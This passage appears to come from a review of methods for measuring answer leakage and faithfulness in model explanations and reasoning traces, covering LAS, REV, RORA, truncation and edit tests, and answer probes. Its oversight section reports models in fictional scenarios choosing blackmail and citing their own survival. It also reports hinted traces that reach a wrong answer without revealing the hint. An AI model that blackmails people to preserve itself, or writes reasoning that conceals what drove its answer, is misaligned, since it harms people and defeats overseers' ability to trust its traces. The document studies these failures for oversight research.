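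The flag is also an unreliable sign that the explanation states the answer, because lucky guesses count as leaks. A reader that learns nothing from an explanation still guesses right a third of the time with three options and half the time on a yes/no question.

An explanation's wording can also reveal the answer without naming it. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) notes that e-SNLI explanations of the form "A is a B" usually go with entailment, and those of the form "A is not a B" with contradiction. A reader can learn this pattern without knowing what A and B are.

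More importantly, a good explanation may make the answer predictable because it is informative. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question that asks in which Spanish-speaking North American country you can get a great cup of coffee. The explanation is that Mexico is one of the largest coffee producers. Anyone who sees the explanation and the answer options, which include a diner and a canteen, can pick Mexico without the question, but the explanation also supplies a relevant fact. Sun and colleagues hand-sorted 1,221 explanations from a later version of CoS-E.

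| | Adds background knowledge | Adds none |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the answer | 82 (6.7%) | 547 (44.8%) |
| Doesn't leak it | 59 (4.8%) | 533 (43.7%) |

Most leaking explanations in this collection were empty. The result differs for ECQA, a more carefully written set of explanations for the same kind of question. Annotators judged 120 ECQA explanations and found that 83% leaked the answer and 86% added background knowledge, so at least 69% did both. With explanations of this quality, LAS puts most of the useful ones in the leaking group.

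The scores also depend on which model is the reader. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5 with RoBERTa, the LAS of human e-SNLI explanations fell from 4.3 to −1.1. Chan and colleagues found that a reader's prior knowledge can hide the effect of an explanation. When they supplied the bare answer as the explanation on e-SNLI, a pretrained reader improved by only 9 points, while one trained from scratch improved by 55. They repeated the comparison with five people on 50 CommonsenseQA questions. To stop people using what they already knew, they shifted every letter by one place in the alphabet, so "hello" became "ifmmp". The gain was 52 points with normal text and 72 with shifted letters.

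Instead of using a separate reader, Sia and colleagues rewrite the item according to the explanation and check whether the explained model changes its verdict as the explanation implies. For example, if a model says that a picture shows a dog barking at a girl and explains that a dog is an animal, it should also accept that the picture shows an animal barking at a girl. The method needs explanations that fit a few logical patterns, and they developed it only for e-SNLI and a version of e-SNLI with pictures.

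### Measuring what an explanation adds to a restated answer

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) compares the explanation with an empty one that merely combines the question and the answer in a sentence, rather than using no explanation as the baseline. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the empty explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

They train two readers. One gets only the empty explanation *b*, and the other gets *b* together with the real explanation *r*. The score compares the probabilities that the two readers give to the answer *y*:

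```
REV = log P(y | r, b) − log P(y | b)
```

If the real explanation raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the explanation only repeats the empty one, the probability should stay at 0.4 and the score should be zero. A negative score means the explanation made the answer less likely. Because the score uses probabilities, it can register a change too small to alter the reader's choice.

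Chen and colleagues compared REV with LAS and Rationale Quality on ECQA. All three measures ranked the human explanations highest, but LAS and Rationale Quality also gave high scores to the empty ones. The researchers then asked crowdworkers about explanations from four sources for 230 questions. REV ranked the sources in the same order as the crowdworkers, while the other two measures swapped the bottom two. This is modest support for REV, since the ranking covers only four sources.

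They also applied REV to early chains of thought on commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and LaMDA, a Google model, 59%, but the average REV score was 0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA. Both models' chains of thought supported whatever answer followed. REV measures support for an answer, so it can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The weak point is the baseline, an empty explanation that already contains the answer. A good reader should be nearly certain of the answer from it, which leaves little for a real explanation to add. On multiple-choice questions some uncertainty remains, probably because the reader has to work out which phrase in the sentence was the answer. For example, the mushroom sentence could equally answer a question about what to keep in the refrigerator. An explanation can therefore score well just by showing which phrase was the answer. *RORA*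 (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 0.436 for an "explanation" that only repeated the question.

### Training a reader to ignore the answer

Jiang and colleagues developed RORA, a three-stage method to measure the information in an explanation apart from any words that leak the answer.

First, they train a text classifier to predict the answer from the explanation alone. The classifier is too simple to follow an argument, so it has to rely on giveaway words. They estimate how much each word contributes to its predictions, average this over the dataset and mark the words whose average is above a threshold.

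Next, a second model rewrites the marked words to fit each possible answer. For example, an explanation of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse says that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses, and it ends with "The answer is True." One copy keeps that ending, and another ends with "The answer is False." The correct answer for both copies is still True. The second model usually doesn't change words that the classifier marked by mistake, because they don't depend on the answer.

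Finally, RORA trains a reader on all the copies, penalizing it if it doesn't work equally well on every version. Because the stated answer is right in some copies and wrong in others, the reader learns to ignore it and use the rest of the text. The score is the average increase in the log probability of the correct answer, compared with a reader that gets only the question.

The table shows the results on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts. A good measure should give the first two columns similar scores, both higher than those of the last two.

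| Measure | Relevant facts | Facts and stated answer | Question and answer restated | Stated answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without its three stages | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | Undefined | 0.131 | Undefined |
| Rationale Quality | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Only RORA passes. The second row is the most informative comparison because it uses the same kind of reader as RORA, but with ordinary training. For a yes/no question, the maximum gain over an even guess is log 2, or 0.693, so a score of 0.673 means the reader could almost always predict the answer. RORA's special training cut that score to 0.119 but barely changed the score of the facts alone, from 0.121 to 0.115, so it removed the effect of the leak with little sign of over-deletion.

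However, these leaks were easy to find because the researchers had added the same sentence pattern every time. On ECQA, where the options differ from question to question, RORA scored the human explanations at 1.30, the restatements at 0.33 and the bare answers at 0.03. REV also ranked the three correctly. LAS scored the bare answers highest, at 0.51, compared with 0.37 for the human explanations.

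Jiang and colleagues also collected human ratings of explanations by four models for 229 StrategyQA questions. RORA's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings of individual explanations, compared with 0.05 for REV's. That is a clear improvement, but it still leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

RORA has settings that control how strictly it corrects for leakage. The researchers chose the threshold for marking words partly by looking at sample outputs. When they set the penalty above about 100, the reader also ignored useful content, and all the scores fell towards zero.

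### Why they didn't simply mask the answer

Jiang and colleagues rejected the simpler method of masking the marked words because the words around a gap can reveal what it contained. In English, "not" attaches to an auxiliary verb, so a masked word between "could" and "ride" is very probably a negation. In pilot experiments, models learned to use such clues. This supports the suspicion that Wu and colleagues' masked traces still leaked some answers, although their readers were not specially trained to exploit the masks.

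Training a reader on a mixture of masked and unmasked explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Jiang and colleagues show this with a small theoretical example, in which the reasoning makes the answer 90% certain and the stated answer makes it fully certain. A reader performs as well as possible on both kinds of text by copying the answer when it is visible and reasoning when it is masked, so the training never discourages copying. Liu's small models behaved the same way. Training discourages copying only if it includes versions with a wrong stated answer.

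### Using these methods on long traces

Almost all the readers in these studies were small, outdated models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The methods could still be useful for reasoning traces, but most need changes.

LAS would fail on unedited traces because most of them state their answer, which would leave the non-leaking group tiny or empty. Splitting the results makes more sense after filtering. Researchers can run a recovery probe on every filtered trace and report the reader's accuracy gain separately for traces where the probe recovers the writer's answer and traces where it doesn't. A large gain in the second group is good evidence that the reasoning helps. A small gain there is harder to interpret, because traces where the probe fails may contain less progress towards the answer. Averaging the two groups' results would hide this difference.

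With its baseline, REV measures what reasoning adds for a reader that already has the answer, which is usually nothing when the answer is a number. This may matter to someone checking the answer, but not to someone running a filter experiment to find out whether the reasoning leads to it. Scoring by probability, however, also works well in force-answer mode, provided that researchers can see the probabilities the reader assigns. If a filtered trace raises the probability of 64 from 5% to 30% while 72 remains the reader's first choice, accuracy doesn't change but the log probability of 64 rises.

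RORA's word detector depends on words that point to the same answer throughout a dataset, such as "True" or "not". In arithmetic, 64 may be the answer to one question and an intermediate result in the next, so averaging over the dataset wouldn't identify it as the answer. A filter would have to find the answer in each trace separately. Researchers could then replace the answer with different numbers in copies of the trace and train a reader on them. This requires many traces and a trainable reader, and the result would describe the retrained reader rather than the original one.

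Wu and colleagues warned DeepSeek-R1 that certain answers were incorrect, but it still benefited from them. Prompting an ordinary reader to disregard the stated answer is therefore not a safe substitute for this training.

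## Whether the result holds for the writer and for human readers

A filtered trace can lead another model to 64 even if the writer reached 64 first and then wrote the steps to justify it. The reader's success therefore doesn't show that the writer used those steps to get its answer.

A drop in the reader's accuracy after filtering is also inconclusive about whether the writer needed the remaining steps. Even if accuracy falls to the no-trace baseline, the writer may have needed every step to reach 64. Once it had written "That gives 64", the writer could answer from that line alone, and so could any reader. Without that line, a weak reader can't do the subtraction that's left, even if the writer got its answer from the same subtraction.

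### Returning the trace to its writer

A closer test puts an edited trace back into the context of the model that wrote it:

1. Save the trace and the writer's answer.
2. Delete the answer, cut the trace short or insert a mistake.
3. Give the writer the same question with the edited trace in its reasoning section, and have it answer at once or continue.
4. Compare the new answer with the original one, whether or not the original was correct.
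5. Repeat this with the unedited trace, because random sampling alone changes some answers.

If editing the trace changes the answer more often than rerunning the model with the trace unedited, the text affects the answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model that wrote the trace may have ignored the text, solved the problem again or inferred the answer from the remaining text.

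Pal and colleagues ran a version of this test with their filter. Their five models averaged 32% on MedCalc-Bench with their own traces, both before and after filtering. But they scored 29% with no trace, so the traces provided little benefit that filtering could remove. Most other tests on the models that wrote the reasoning alter it instead of removing the answer.

### Early tests with cuts and mistakes

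Two tests from before reasoning models were common have shaped much of the later work. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a chat model with 175 billion parameters, whose traces averaged four sentences. In the first test, they cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. In the second, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the chat model regenerated the rest of the trace. The last two columns give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all positions of the cut or the mistake.

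| Question set | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Changed by a cut | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 11% | 20% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
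| ARC Challenge (science) | 88% | 90% | 5% | 11% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model depended on its trace most for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could answer without the trace. On LogiQA, the trace raised accuracy by only one point, yet cutting it changed about a quarter of the answers. The retained share is based on accuracy, so it would not reflect this kind of influence.

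Both tests removed most stated answers without using a filter, because the model almost always gave its answer in the last few sentences. The cuts left those sentences out, and the second test replaced them with new text.

On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to produce less faithful reasoning. But a larger model can also answer more questions correctly without reasoning first, so its answer can stay the same even when it uses the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe how the model reached its answers.

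### Changing the conclusion of a trace

Many reasoning models write a short explanation between the trace and the final answer, which gives them another chance to reason. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, tested how much this matters in six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They changed the end of a trace to support a different option. Some of the new endings only claimed that the other option was correct, while others argued for it. The table shows how often each model adopted the new conclusion on GPQA Diamond when it had written the rest of the trace itself.

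| Model | Bare claim, explanation allowed | Bare claim, immediate answer | Argument, explanation allowed | Argument, immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | 31% | 88% | 29% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 50% | 83% | 37% | 45% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 37% | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 19% | 40% | 58% | 75% |
| QwQ-32B | 14% | 6% | 28% | 38% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 14% | 29% | 32% | 58% |

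When the two smallest models had to answer at once, they usually copied a bare claim that contradicted their own reasoning. They copied it much less often when they could write an explanation first. Researchers who return a filtered trace to the model that wrote it therefore need to control this explanation as well as the trace.

QwQ rarely adopted the new conclusion. It may have relied on the reasoning before the new ending, or it may have copied its original answer from earlier in the trace. Removing the original answer before adding the new ending would help distinguish these explanations.

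Skywork-OR1, a version of R1-Distill-32B with further reinforcement learning, followed the arguments less often than the original. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model less responsive to its trace. One pair of models is weak evidence for that, especially since a model can also reject a false conclusion because it used the earlier steps.

In another experiment, they inserted a step that restated the answer options incorrectly, for example by shifting every label by one. A model passed if it pointed out the error and kept its conclusion, or if it changed its conclusion to match the new labels. With their own GPQA Diamond traces, the models passed 46% to 61% of the time on average. The wording of the step made a large difference. QwQ passed 43% of the time when the shifted labels came in an ordinary step and 73% in a step that revised earlier work.

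A model fails this test if it seems to accept the wrong step but still reaches its original conclusion. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that also inserts flawed reasoning, classifies this "silent correction" as unfaithful. The final answer may be right, but the text doesn't show how the model got past the error.

### Rerunning the writer from each sentence

Some sentences matter because of what the model writes after them, and forcing an answer can't measure this effect. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore compared forced answers with complete reruns. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, averaging 144 sentences.

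The researchers made the model answer immediately at each sentence, 100 times per sentence. Separately, they removed the sentence and everything after it, and had the model continue from that point 100 times. They compared the final answers from runs that kept the sentence with those from runs in which the model wrote something different in its place.

Calculations were the most influential sentences when measured with forced answers, but plans and expressions of doubt ranked higher in the reruns. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero. In sentence 13, it started converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Accuracy in the reruns rose sharply at that sentence, but forced answers didn't show its importance because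 the model had not yet done the conversion.

Ten problems and one model are too few to say how much force-answer mode undervalues plans in general.

Reruns have their own difficulty because a model may bring back an idea after researchers delete it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept rerunning the model until the deleted idea no longer appeared anywhere in the trace. They also compared ways of inserting a new idea, using fictional scenarios in which models could blackmail someone or expose private information. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces had little effect on the model's decision. Sentences that the model had generated at that point, with the same intended meaning, had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely.

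The writer would also be unlikely to produce a filtered trace itself, because the trace sets up a calculation and then skips the result. The writer may ignore such a trace or fill in the missing result, so the test could understate how much it used the original. One way to avoid this is to cut the trace just before the answer first appears and have the writer continue from there many times. If it nearly always reaches its original answer, and does so much less often from the question alone, the steps before the cut probably guided it.

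### When the writer settles on an answer

Forcing a model to answer at regular intervals also shows when its answer stops changing. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that a reasoning model settled on its final answer before the end of the trace in 88% of traces on one problem set and 83% on another. In half of all traces, it settled within the first 36% of the text. It stated the answer explicitly later, so a filter that removes those statements leaves a lot of text that the model wrote after it had settled.

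When a model settles on its answer depends strongly on the task. In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025), models most often settled near the very start of the trace on factual questions, about 80% of the way through on GSM8K and MATH-500, and about 90% of the way through on GPQA and AIME. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes a simpler test that kept only the first quarter of each trace, and nearly half of the originally correct solutions stayed correct.

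A forced answer shows which answer a model would give if interrupted, but not whether the text so far reveals that answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) compared the two in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a probe to predict each model's final answer from its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same partial traces and report which answer, if any, the model had committed to.

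On MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before Gemini could identify the answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. They improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but a moderate gap remained for GPT-OSS.

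Gemini had instructions to decline when the text wasn't enough to identify an answer. The gap on MMLU therefore measures what the text disclosed, and a capable reader might have worked out the answer sooner. Text written after the writer has settled on an answer can also be useful. A reader who doesn't know a historical term can learn from a paragraph about it, even if the writer knew the answer before writing it. A filter experiment would count that paragraph as helpful reasoning.

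Studies of what a model has decided before its trace begins give conflicting results. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examined decisions about whether to call an external tool. A simple probe could predict some of them before the model had written anything. Shifting the model's activations reversed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the trace often justified the new decision.

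*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B's answers were considerably harder to predict in advance than those of ordinary chat models on all but one dataset, and that shifting its activations hardly ever changed an answer. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies a model that decides whether to intervene, a probe's AUROC was 0.66 before the reasoning, barely above the 0.63 achievable from the input text alone, and 0.98 afterwards. With reasoning switched off, the AUROC was already 0.997 at the point where reasoning would have begun. A finding about one model, or even one mode of a model, may therefore not apply to another.

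### What this means for people who oversee models

A trace can lead a reader to the writer's answer without mentioning what caused the writer to choose it. Macar and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The hinted option was always wrong. They found 40 questions on which the hint made a 14-billion-parameter model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose the hinted option. For each question, they selected a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

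They then gave the same model the question without the hint, followed by longer and longer openings of the trace. The more of the trace it received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so a single sentence stating the answer can't explain all of it. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint.

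A filter experiment could well classify these traces as useful, and a person reading them would have no reason to suspect a hint. Macar and colleagues chose the traces by hand because the traces didn't mention the hint, so their experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

Traces can also contain reasons that had little effect on the model's decision. In the blackmail scenario, four models sometimes wrote that their own survival mattered more than ethical concerns. Removing these statements barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, while removing sentences in which they planned it had a larger effect. An overseer who took the alarming statements about survival as the motive would probably have been wrong.

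To check for a suspected influence, such as a hint or the name on a job application, an overseer has to remove it from the prompt and run the writer again. The trace is probably more informative on problems the writer can't solve without it, as the results on algebra and GPQA Diamond suggest.

### Human readers

People may use a trace very differently from how models do. The traces in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged about 4,200 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, which would take most people more than ten minutes to read. Many would presumably skip to the conclusion, which filtering removes.

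Pal and colleagues asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to judge traces for ten MedCalc-Bench problems. The traces came from GPT-OSS, DAPO and two ensembles, and each participant saw five examples. Participants used five-point scales to rate how clear the steps were, how easily the answer followed and how confident they were that they had understood. They also ranked the traces by how understandable they were.

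Traces that are about equally useful to models can differ greatly in how clear people find them. Filtered traces from all four sources gave models nearly the same accuracy, between 38% and 40%, but the ensemble of QwQ and DAPO scored 1.58 points higher for clarity than GPT-OSS, and DAPO alone scored 1.16 points higher.

Sources that produced more agreement among models also tended to get higher ratings, but four sources are too few to establish a relationship. The statistical tests are also inconsistent. The 0.41-point difference in clarity between DAPO and the best ensemble is not significant in one test but highly significant in another, reported in the appendix.

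The larger limitation is that participants rated the traces without using them to solve anything. Pal and colleagues explain that this was because many lacked the medical expertise for the calculations. Such participants could easily have found a wrong trace clear. Pal and colleagues also don't say whether participants saw the traces with or without the answers, so we can't tell from the ratings how removing the answer affects people.

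Pal and colleagues cite two other studies that give further reason not to rely on impressions. By their account, Levy and colleagues (2025) found that people misinterpret reasoning traces, and Bhambri and colleagues (2025) found that people don't necessarily rank accurate traces higher. Hase and colleagues did ask people to predict answers, but from explanations only a sentence or two long.

To test whether people can use the reasoning itself, researchers would have to give them questions they can attempt and measure their decisions. The conditions could be the same as for models, but a person who has seen an answer can't be made to forget it. Each participant should therefore see each question in only one condition, with the conditions rotated among participants.

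The questions should include some that the writer got wrong. If people make fewer mistakes on these with the filtered trace than with the full one, removing the recommendation has helped them avoid copying an error. To measure learning, researchers could later give participants similar questions without any trace. Someone who copied 64 without understanding why to subtract the 8 patients would get the first clinic question right but couldn't apply the method to a different clinic.
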